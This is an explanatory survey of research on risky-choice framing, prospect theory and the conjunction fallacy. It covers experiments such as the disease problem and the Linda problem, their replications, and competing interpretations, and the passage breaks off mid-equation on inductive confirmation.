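| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | 1/3 probability that 600 will be saved, 2/3 that none will: 28% |
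| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 will: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so the two sure options have the same outcome, as do the two gambles. Someone may reasonably prefer either the sure option or the gamble, but description invariance requires the same preference in both versions. The sure option was chosen by 72 per cent of students in the first version and 22 per cent in the second. If the two groups were alike, at least half of these students would have chosen the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

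This inference relies on comparing groups, but Tversky and Kahneman also caught individuals in an inconsistency. They asked 150 people to make two decisions side by side:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance to lose $1,000

Most people (73 per cent) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. This combination is better by $10 whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

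### Prospect theory's two curves

According to prospect theory, a person first forms a picture of the options, which includes a reference point that separates gains from losses. The person then values each option by its gains and losses from that point, whereas economists had usually applied expected utility to total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman published the standard formulas in 1992. A gain of x has the value

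v(x) = x^0.88,

and a loss of x has the value

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88.

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before. The difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120, and the same is true of losses. This makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to matter more than an equal gain.

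People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The formula produces these weights:

| Stated probability | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for gains | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 |
| Weight for losses | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.454 | 0.775 | 0.945 |

Small probabilities get too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little. The weights change fastest near impossibility and certainty.

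Tversky and Kahneman estimated the numbers in the formulas from 25 graduate students, each of whom spent three hour-long sessions choosing between gambles and lists of sure amounts. These choices showed how much certain money each gamble was worth to each student, and the numbers in the formulas are medians across the students. Four of the gambles illustrate the main pattern:

| Gamble | Average outcome | Median worth to the students | Worth by the formulas |
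|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

The students overvalued small chances of a gain, as buyers of lottery tickets do, and would pay more than the average loss to remove a small risk, as buyers of insurance do. When a gain was likely they were cautious, and when a loss was likely they took risks to escape it. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four tendencies. The formulas were fitted to these data, so the close agreement in the last two columns does not show that they can predict new choices.

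Gambles with even chances of winning and losing tested the students' loss aversion. The median student would risk losing $100 only for a chance to win at least $202. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites a later meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates, in which losses counted on average 1.955 times as much as gains.

The 1979 version of the theory gave each outcome a separate weight, which could make a gamble with many outcomes appear better than it was. Suppose one gamble offers a 10 per cent chance of $100, and another offers ten prizes from $90 to $99, each with a 1 per cent chance. The second gamble is worse. But each 1 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.055, so the ten weights add up to 0.55, while the single 10 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.186. The second gamble would therefore appear far better. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that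 people notice and discard such options before weighing them.

The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, ranks the prizes instead. The weight of each prize is w applied to the chance of winning at least that much, minus w applied to the chance of winning more. The ten weights then add up to w(0.10), which is 0.186, and the better gamble gets the higher value. A corresponding rule applies to losses, starting from the worst.

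### What the formulas imply for the disease and for Allais

If the words "will be saved" lead people to count from 600 deaths, both programmes offer gains. The sure option is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. For the gamble, the weight of 1/3 is 0.336, so its worth is

0.336 × 600^0.88 ≈ 94.

The gamble is worth about 0.88 of the sure gain, so people refuse it. If the word "die" leads people to count from no deaths, the sure option is worth −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −439. The weight of 2/3 is 0.564 for losses, so the gamble is worth

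0.564 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −353.

The gamble hurts about 0.81 as much as the sure loss, so people take it.

Loss aversion doesn't affect this result, because the 2.25 multiplies both options in the second version and doesn't appear in the first. For gains, a probability of 1/3 gets a weight of almost exactly 1/3, so nearly all of the difference between the options comes from the diminishing value of further lives. For losses, the value curve alone would make the gamble about 95% as bad as the sure loss, so most of the difference comes from underweighting the 2/3 probability.

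The calculation assumes that people value lives by a formula estimated from choices about money. It also assumes the two reference points, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that there was no formal theory of framing to predict them.

The curve for probabilities also explains why people can choose both A and D. Moving from certainty to a 99 per cent chance reduces the weight by 0.088, but moving from 11 to 10 per cent reduces it by only 0.009. In gamble B, the 500 million has a weight of 0.186, and the 100 million has a weight of 0.912 − 0.186, or about 0.725. A is therefore better than B if

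v(100) > 0.186 v(500) + 0.725 v(100),

which holds if 500 million is worth less than 1.47 times as much as 100 million. D is better than C if 0.186 v(500) is more than 0.195 v(100), so 500 million must be worth more than 1.05 times as much. Expected utility theory puts both limits at 1.1, which leaves no room for choosing A and D. Prospect theory leaves room for anyone whose ratio is between 1.05 and 1.47.

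However, under the 1992 formula for values, the ratio is 5^0.88, or 4.12, so people should choose B. The exponent would have to be below about 0.24 to fit Allais's prizes. Someone who already considers 100 million francs a vast fortune may well value money that way, but Tversky and Kahneman's students chose among gambles of up to $400.

The formulas do better when the prizes differ less. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky reported that 82 per cent of 72 people preferred a sure 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In a second choice, 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. The formulas predict both preferences. They also predict the choices with $30 and $45. A sure $30 is worth 19.9 and an 80 per cent chance of $45 is worth 17.3, but when the probabilities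 are divided by four, a 25 per cent chance of $30 is worth 5.8 and a 20 per cent chance of $45 is worth 7.4.

### Replications

In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave the problems from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currencies. They replicated the original results for 94 per cent of the problems, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

For the disease problem and its relatives, researchers usually report effect sizes as d, the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. Kühberger collected the main estimates:

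| Evidence | Size of the framing effect |
|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of over 100 studies with about 30,000 people (1998) | d = 0.31 |
| Extended meta-analysis, corrected for unpublished results (2018) | d = 0.52 |
| Many Labs replication project (2014) | d = 0.60 |
| Survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries (2022) | h = 0.61 |

The measure h expresses the difference between two percentages and is similar in size to d. The Many Labs figure is especially trustworthy because the project counted every participating laboratory's result, including the failures. An effect of 0.60 corresponds roughly to 64 per cent of one group and 36 per cent of the other choosing the gamble. The original experiment had an h of about 1.05, so later effects are a little over half as large.

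Researchers also disagree about what counts as success, which the average does not show. If 33 per cent choose the sure option when reading about lives saved and 10 per cent when reading about deaths, wording has an effect, but most people gamble in both versions. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameter values predicts that most people will refuse the gamble in the first version and take it in the second. A 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies like the disease problem fits this prediction, with 63 per cent choosing the sure gain and 41 per cent the sure loss. Kühberger points out that about a quarter of the original participants in each group chose against the theory. Without an account of how much people vary or err, nobody can say whether that is too many for the theory to be right.

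Prospect theory also predicts that the usual pattern reverses when probabilities are small, with people gambling over gains and playing safe over losses. Under its formulas, a 5 per cent chance of saving everyone is worth about 1.8 times the sure gain, and a 5 per cent chance of losing everyone is about 1.6 times as bad as the sure loss. The 1999 meta-analysis did not find this reversal.

Real money makes some difference. Experimenters cannot easily take money from participants, so they may give someone $6 and offer a choice between losing $4 for certain and a 2/3 chance of losing it all. The same choice framed as a gain is between a sure $2 and a 1/3 chance of $6. In 2002, Kühberger and colleagues found the usual framing effect with larger payoffs, whether real or imaginary, but with small payoffs people gambled in both versions.

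Starlings also respond to a reference point. In 2002 Barnaby Marsh and Alex Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between a key that always delivered four pellets and one that delivered two or six with equal probability. Every outcome was therefore a gain for birds used to one pellet and a loss for birds used to seven. The shift in their willingness to gamble was similar to that of people. This supports the idea that animals judge outcomes against expectations, but it is not a failure of description invariance, because the two groups had different experiences, not just different descriptions.

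### Whether "200 people" means exactly 200

The charge that participants are inconsistent assumes that the two sure options are identical. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many participants do not read them that way. Someone who says that a job requires two years' experience usually means at least two. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the sure option is better on average than the gamble. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the sure option is worse. A person who maximises expected lives saved would then choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

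Mandel found that most participants did read the numbers as "at least", and that the framing effect vanished when the problem said "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had found a clear framing effect with "exactly" in 2013.

The descriptions also differ in completeness, since the gamble's description includes both the people who live and the people who die, while the sure option's includes only one group. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested all combinations of partial and complete descriptions with 906 people online and 521 students. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 adults in the United States. Each participant saw one type of description and made four choices, about a disease,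 a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives the percentage of choices for the gamble, with the wording adapted to the original 600 people.

| Options in the version about saving | Gamble | Options in the version about dying | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved, or the full gamble (standard) | 23.8% | 400 die, or the full gamble (standard) | 47.5% |
| 200 saved and 400 not saved, or the full gamble | 25.0% | 200 do not die and 400 die, or the full gamble | 34.9% |
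| 200 saved, or 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 36.7% | 400 die, or 2/3 chance that 600 die | 29.6% |
| 200 saved, or 2/3 chance that none are saved | 11.3% | 400 die, or 1/3 chance that none die | 82.3% |
| 400 not saved, or 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 62.0% | 200 do not die, or 2/3 chance that 600 die | 20.7% |

The standard wording produced a difference of about 24 percentage points, though even in the version about deaths, participants chose the sure option slightly more than half the time. Other wordings increased the difference to 71 points or reversed it. Prospect theory as it stands cannot explain these changes, because the missing half of each description can be worked out by subtraction, and the theory's formulas have no term for what a description leaves out.

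Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed in 1991, explains several framing effects. People reduce numbers to a gist, so the sure option, "200 people will be saved", becomes "some people will be saved", and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will be". Some is better than possibly none, so they choose the sure option. In the version about deaths, "some die" is worse than "some die or nobody dies", so they gamble. If the gamble doesn't mention that nobody may be saved, the usual framing effect disappears because there is no longer a contrast between "some" and "none". If the gamble mentions only that possibility, the effect grows.

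DeKay and Dou made slightly better predictions with a simpler rule. They scored a description +1 if it mentioned only the good part of an outcome, −1 if it mentioned only the bad part and 0 if it mentioned both, then subtracted the sure option's score from the gamble's. The standard problem gets −1 in the version about saving and +1 in the version about dying, so the rule predicts more gambling in the second. Mandel's "at least" reading can produce the same scores, since "at least 200 saved" makes an option better and "at least 400 die" makes it worse.

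None of these explanations originally predicted a difference between complete descriptions. If people are told that 200 live and 400 die, nothing is missing, and "200" can't mean "at least 200" because the numbers add up to 600. Many earlier, smaller studies had found no framing effect with complete descriptions. DeKay found one of about 10 points in a study of 477 people, which confirmed his earlier result with Dou.

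DeKay then improved the scoring rule by treating "400 people will not be saved" as less bad than "no people will be saved". In the best-fitting version, the first scored −0.23 and the second −1. This accounts for the remaining effect, because "not saved" no longer fully cancels "saved", and "not die" no longer fully cancels "die". DeKay devised this rule after seeing the results, but it also outperformed the rival scoring rules on the 2024 data.

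Ambiguity and missing information therefore explain a large part of the original framing effect, perhaps more than half. But even when people are given complete facts, about one choice in ten still seems to depend on whether the outcomes are described as people saved or people dying.

### Wording as information and as a source of reasons

A listener may learn different things even from complete and equivalent descriptions, because speakers do not choose their words at random. In 2003 Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson asked people to describe a cup filled to the halfway mark. The participants were more likely to call it half empty if it had been full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably infer that the cup used to contain more.

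Shlomi Sher and McKenzie later applied this idea to framing in general. Speakers tend to describe something by a property that exceeds what they expected. Saying that 200 people will be saved may therefore imply that the result is a good one, and saying that 400 will die may imply that it is a bad one. Kühberger accepts much of this argument and concludes that framing effects are evidence of sensible communication more than of irrationality.

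The explanation does not apply if participants know that a coin toss determined the wording, because the wording then carries no hint about the speaker's opinion and they should ignore it. Sher and McKenzie regard two wordings as completely equivalent only in this kind of case. Participants in the disease problem are not told how the experimenters chose the wording, so they may be drawing a reasonable inference from a choice that was in fact arbitrary. The inference is harder to defend when a problem gives exact scientific estimates, as this one does, since a speaker's implied approval does not save any more people.

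In 2022 the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez made the more radical claim that someone can rationally value an act differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both are of the same act, because each description draws attention to different reasons. His example is Agamemnon, who in a Greek tragedy must decide whether to kill his daughter Iphigenia as a sacrifice to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon can see the act as obeying Artemis or as murdering his child.

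This is plausible for Agamemnon, who has a duty to a goddess and another to his daughter. It is less plausible for the disease problem, where every reason to save 200 people is also a reason to prevent their deaths. Kühberger suggests a similar contrast with a project described as having either a 70 per cent chance of success or a 30 per cent chance of failure. Bermúdez's argument may justify conflicting feelings about a choice, but a person still has to combine the reasons into a decision, and description invariance applies to that decision.

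Explanations based on conversation cover some cases that prospect theory doesn't. People rate mince more favourably as "80% lean" than as "20% fat", although no risk is involved. Kühberger describes this effect as fairly well supported. By contrast, meta-analyses find very small differences or none in how well people are persuaded by messages about the benefits of an action, such as taking a cancer test, and messages about the dangers of skipping it. A general theory of framing would need to explain both this difference and the disease problem.

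### The same patterns without risk

Prospect theory is about risk, and economists often treat its curves as descriptions of people's tastes. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, reported that the same curves appear when there is no risk. According to the blog Data Colada, participants said how much they valued a lottery, such as a 10 per cent chance of $25, and a "mirror" of it, such as 10 per cent of $25 for certain, which is a complicated way of describing $2.50.

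Participants valued lotteries and mirrors almost identically. With mirrors, they overvalued a small percentage of a prize and undervalued a large one, though there were no probabilities to misjudge. They also appeared loss averse even when they could not lose. Participants who showed one of these patterns strongly with mirrors tended to show it strongly with lotteries too. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

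Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake on questions that checked whether they understood the task. These participants chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Their answers drove the similarity, which is what we would expect if they mistook mirrors for lotteries.

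Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the pattern disappears only if one both excludes everyone who made a mistake and looks at the median answer. Among the remaining quarter, the mean valuation of mirrors still shows the pattern. That could happen if most of these people valued mirrors correctly while a minority made large errors in the same direction. If so, complexity can produce the curves in some people, but the typical participant who understood the task valued guaranteed amounts correctly.

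Even if Oprea is entirely right, the formulas of prospect theory can still describe people's choices between gambles, but the interpretation of the curves would change. An adviser should respect someone's refusal of a good gamble if the person dislikes risk, but should explain the arithmetic if the person has miscalculated.

It is difficult to tell mistakes from legitimate attitudes to risk. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying choices that people could improve. The first is to look for specific misconceptions, and the second is to ask people how confident they are in their choices. The third is to check whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is clearly a mistake, as with Oprea's mirrors. In their experiments on risky choice, the three methods identified different choices as mistakes and had conflicting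 implications for which attitudes to risk are legitimate.

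## The conjunction fallacy and the dispute over what it shows, 1983 to the present

The conjunction rule is that "A and B" can never be more probable than A. It holds whatever anyone values or believes, whereas whether a choice between gambles is a mistake often depends on what the person values. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that most people break the rule when "A and B" fits a description better than A does. Other researchers have replicated the finding many times but still disagree about whether people who give this answer reasoned badly or sensibly answered a different question.

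### Linda

The best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student she studied philosophy, was concerned with discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. Five were fillers, such as the statement that she sells insurance. The other three were that she is active in the feminist movement, that she is a bank teller, and that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

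Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so "bank teller and feminist" cannot be more probable than "bank teller", though it sounds more like Linda. When 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, 85 per cent put feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. That order is reasonable for resemblance, but people who ranked the statements by probability produced almost the same one, with a correlation of 0.98 between the average ranks.

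Tversky and Kahneman then tried a series of changes that should have made the rule easier to see:

| Task | People | Ranked or rated the combination above "bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements: students with no statistics | 88 | 89% |
| The same: graduate and medical students who had studied some statistics | 53 | 90% |
| The same: doctoral students in decision science | 32 | 85% |
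| Choose the more probable of the two key statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the two statements from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| The same: graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |
| Rate the two, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which of the two to bet on, for $10 | 60 | 56% |

In a between-subject version, 86 students without statistical training each saw a list with either the combination or its separate parts. On average, they ranked the combination 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is the most probable.

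The list of eight, unlike the between-subject version, lets participants compare the key statements if they notice them, and showing only those two practically forces the comparison. Tversky and Kahneman had expected even untrained students to notice the repetition in the list and apply the conjunction rule, but the fallacy was as common with the list as the between-subject results suggested. Training in statistics made a difference only when the two statements were shown without the others.

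Even an explanation failed to persuade many people. Of 58 students who read an argument for each answer, 65 per cent preferred the argument that Linda resembles an active feminist more than a bank teller to the argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet almost everyone followed the conjunction rule when the problem described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, so the personality sketch must cause the error.

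### Physicians, word endings and heart attacks

Physicians committed the conjunction fallacy even on medical questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank six possible symptoms by probability. One problem described a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91 per cent ranked a combination like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above the rare symptom. Of the 62 who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had understood that the patient might have other symptoms too. When Tversky and Kahneman discussed the answers with another 24 physicians, most seemed surprised and dismayed at their mistake, and none defended it.

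Legal training may offer more protection. Wojciechowski and Pothos (2018), in *Is There a Conjunction Fallacy in Legal Probabilistic Decision Making*, asked 40 Polish judges, 40 prosecutors and attorneys, and 40 laypeople to rate the guilt of suspects in pairs of crimes. The laypeople rated a suspect more likely to have committed both crimes than either crime alone. But in each case different people rated the single crimes and the pair, and the participants were contacts of one of the researchers.

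Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments used neither a character sketch nor the word "probable". They asked 52 people how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked 53 others about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, but the median estimates were 13.4 for the first and 4.7 for the second. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of. Students given a minute to write some down produced an average of 6.4, compared with 2.9 for words with "n" as the sixth letter.

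No participant in the original experiment saw both questions. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, put both to the same 31 people, only 26 per cent estimated more "-ing" words. The original experiment therefore shows how people search their memories, but few would give inconsistent estimates if asked both questions.

Small changes to the questions also reduced errors in a problem about a health survey of men in British Columbia. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65 per cent gave the higher figure for the combination. The share fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, to 25 per cent when the questions asked "how many" of 100 men, and to 11 per cent with both changes. People evidently can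 apply the conjunction rule, and they do so more often when the problem makes it easier to see.

### "Bank teller" heard as "not a feminist"

A person who hears "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter statement to mean that she is not a feminist. Judging the longer statement more probable would then not break any rule of probability, because feminist bank tellers may well outnumber non-feminist ones among women like Linda.

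Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed several attempts to prevent this reading:

| Experiment and change | Fallacies before | Fallacies after |
|---|---|---|
| Messer and Griggs (1993): a phrase added to "bank teller" to make clear that she could be a feminist or not | 77% | 56% |
| Macdonald and Gilhooly (1990): "may or may not be active", in a prediction about Linda ten years on | 75% | 21% |
| Morier and Borgida (1984): "bank teller who is not a feminist" added as a further option | 80% | 77% |

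The third change is the most informative, because someone who sees "bank teller who is not a feminist" in the list has little reason to take plain "bank teller" to mean the same thing. The rate hardly moved, but the same change reduced it from 77 to 49 per cent in a similar problem about an accountant called Bill. The large drop in Macdonald and Gilhooly's experiment is hard to interpret, because they also changed the question to one about the future.

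In 1991 Don Dulany and Denis Hilton asked 61 people who had just answered the Linda problem what they had taken "bank teller" to mean. Of the 32 who had committed the fallacy, 16 had understood the term as the experimenters intended. On that count, the true rate of the fallacy was 26 per cent of all participants. This figure could be too low, because people who sense that they have made a mistake may choose an interpretation that excuses it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer conclude from the whole set of experiments that between 20 and 50 per cent of people take "bank teller" to imply "not a feminist", which leaves many fallacies unexplained even at the upper figure.

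### "And" read as "or"

In "We invited friends and colleagues", the guests include anyone who is either a friend or a colleague. In 1997 Ralph Hertwig suggested that people might read "bank tellers and active feminists" in the same way, as everyone in either group. He asked groups of 30 students in Munich to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Almost a third of those who saw the version with "and" asked the experimenter which meaning was intended.

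Kahneman doubted that this explained his own results. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, report what they called an adversarial collaboration, in which the two opponents designed experiments together and Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as "or", and predicted that it would remove the effect. Kahneman predicted that it would not. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, later repeated the test with 1,032 people. Each participant estimated only one of the quantities in the table, as a number out of 100 women like Linda:

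| Description | 2001, with one filler category | 2001, with no filler | 2001, with five fillers, ranked first | 2021, with no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 58.4 |

Kahneman's prediction was correct in the first experiment. Hertwig suggested leaving out the filler category ("high school teachers"), and in the second experiment the effect disappeared, as he had predicted. Kahneman suggested adding more fillers, and the effect returned. He concluded that people compare types of person when they see fillers, but study the wording when they see a single category. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for the combination almost unchanged,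 so an experimenter could create or remove the effect by choosing fillers.

The 2021 experiment had no fillers, so by both men's explanations "and are" should have removed the effect. Instead, it produced nearly the same estimate as plain "and", and both were about twice the estimate for bank tellers. This is better evidence than the 2001 result because each group had more than 250 people, compared with about 96 in 2001. It suggests that the result that surprised Kahneman was a fluke or specific to those students.

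The collaborators also described James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family, and asked about Republicans and artists. Reading "and" as "or" may have mattered here. Without fillers, the average estimates in 2001 were 19.8 for Republicans, 45.1 for artists and 42.7 for "Republicans and artists", but only 20.0 for "Republicans and are artists". Chandrashekar and colleagues found no effect for James with either wording, so a description that fits only one part of a combination does not always produce the fallacy.

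Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, looked for a problem that was harder to misread. Participants read that Scandinavia has Europe's highest percentage of people with blond hair and blue eyes, though every combination of hair and eye colour occurs there. They then judged which group was most probable, or most numerous, among Scandinavians: people with blond hair, people with blond hair and blue eyes, or people with blond hair but not blue eyes. The last option discourages people from reading "blond hair" as "blond hair but not blue eyes". The experimenters also checked how each participant understood "and". Most took it to mean that both things were true, and they still committed the fallacy.

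Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, again attributed the answers to reasonable inferences about what "and" means. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, used the 2008 paper's procedure in two new experiments and obtained results that contradicted it. They also objected that a word can have many meanings across the language without being ambiguous in a particular sentence. Under some of the other meanings, the answers would still be wrong. "She got married and had a baby" suggests an order of events, but it still cannot be more probable than "she got married".

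### "Probable" read as "plausible"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that the more serious ambiguity is in the word "probable". In everyday use, a probable story is a believable one. Listeners assume that a speaker's remarks are relevant. If "probable" had its mathematical meaning, the sketch of Linda would be irrelevant, because the conjunction rule settles the comparison without it. Listeners therefore look for a meaning that makes the sketch relevant.

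Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students to solve the Linda problem and then explain "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Fifteen committed the fallacy. Only 7 of the group's 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students gave no mathematical explanation. The most common explanation was "possibility". The students gave these explanations after answering the problem, but a second experiment tested more directly whether a non-mathematical reading of "probability" contributed to the fallacy. Participants first judged how good an example Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. Her description was relevant to that question, so they had no reason to repeat the same judgment when asked about probability. The rate of fallacies fell from 88 to 59 per cent, and from 82 to 27 per cent among people who thought aloud.

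Asking "how many" had an even larger effect. When people estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists, and both, only 13 per cent committed the fallacy. When the problem mentioned the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, Linda, was a bank teller, the rate was 67 per cent. The form of the question seems to matter more than mentioning a number, since asking "how many" without giving the number produced a rate of only 16 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman had supposed that mentioning a definite number of people makes it easy to see that one group contains the other. Part of the improvement comes from having people estimate instead of rank, which by itself lowers the rate by about 30 percentage points.

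These results fit the idea that people take "probable" to mean "plausible", but the experiments by Mellers and Chandrashekar show that this idea can't explain every case. Their participants also answered "how many" questions, which people are unlikely to read as being about plausibility, and still gave larger numbers for the smaller class when different people judged each class. Asking for numbers reduces the error mainly when the same people see both questions.

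Bets provide another test, since a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does. In the Linda problem, betting reduced the rate of the fallacy to 56 per cent. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), Sides, Osherson and colleagues used statements that were clearly conjunctions and found the fallacy as often with bets as without. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson worded their bets to discourage people from reading "A" as "A and not B", and still found frequent violations.

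One of Tversky and Kahneman's bets is weaker evidence for the conjunction fallacy than it seems. They described 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence appeared. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65 per cent chose GRGRRR over RGRRR, although RGRRR appears whenever GRGRRR does. But some students may have thought that only the number of each colour mattered, not the order. Under that reading GRGRRR was the better choice, because two greens in six rolls have a probability of 0.082 and one green in five rolls has a probability of 0.041.

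Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, offer a newer version of the argument about meaning. They propose that people judge how little an event would surprise them, because surprises show that their picture of the world is wrong. Four heads in a row suggest a biased coin more strongly than four heads followed by two tails do, so the longer sequence is less surprising. They prove that such a measure must sometimes break the conjunction rule, and they found fewer violations when they reworded problems so that there was nothing to learn. But their measure is not probability, and Tversky and Kahneman, who had used the same example in 1983, remarked that it would be absurd to bet on the longer sequence just because it is less surprising.

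Misreading can therefore explain many of the answers to the original Linda problem, perhaps half or more, but it does not explain the violations that remain in experiments designed to prevent misreading.

### Averaging the parts

Representativeness explains why a combination that fits Linda seems more probable, but it has trouble explaining the same error when the parts of the combination are unrelated. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that Mr F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The combination was chosen by 58 per cent. When the combination was instead "Mr F. has had a heart attack and Mr G. is over 55", with Mr G. a stranger to Mr F., 29 per cent still chose it. The link between age and heart attacks explains the difference between the two figures, but the errors of the 29 per cent must have another explanation.

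One candidate is averaging. In 1997 Edmund Fantino and colleagues proposed that people judge the two parts separately and take a value in between. Suppose someone puts the probability that Linda is a bank teller at 0.10 and that she is a feminist at 0.80. The average is 0.45, well above 0.10. In a later version by Håkan Nilsson and colleagues, people give more weight to the less probable part. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the answer would be

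0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.31,

which is still a fallacy. Averaging makes the fallacy a normal result of combining two unequal numbers, and the further apart they are, the larger it should be.

Lu (2015), in *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, found that the fallacy became more common as the gap between the parts grew, and that people usually ranked the combination between its parts. Lu's explanation does not assume that people do arithmetic. When they compare "bank teller" with "bank teller and feminist", they may ignore the element the two share and base their preference on "feminist", which suits Linda better.

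Averaging cannot produce a double fallacy, in which the combination seems more probable than either part. It also leaves out how well the parts go together. Tversky and Kahneman described Bill as unimaginative and lifeless, and people thought it likely that he was bored by music. But they judged "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either part, because the two conflict. No formula that uses only the separate probabilities of the parts can reflect such a conflict.

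### Support instead of probability

Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and colleagues proposed that people report inductive confirmation, meaning how far the evidence raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis. A hypothesis can gain a great deal of support and remain improbable. Suppose that 5 per cent of all women are bank tellers and a tenth of those are feminists, while among women who fit Linda's description, 2 per cent are bank tellers and half of those are feminists:

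| | All women | Women like Linda | Effect of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 5% | 2% | multiplied by 0.4 |
| Bank teller and feminist | 0.5% | 1% | multiplied by 2 |

These numbers obey the conjunction rule in both columns. Yet the description counts against "bank teller" and in favour of "bank teller and feminist". If T is "bank teller", F is "feminist" and E is the description, the reason is that

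P(T and F given E) / P(T and F) = [P(T given E) / P(T)] × [P(F given T and E) / P(F given T)].

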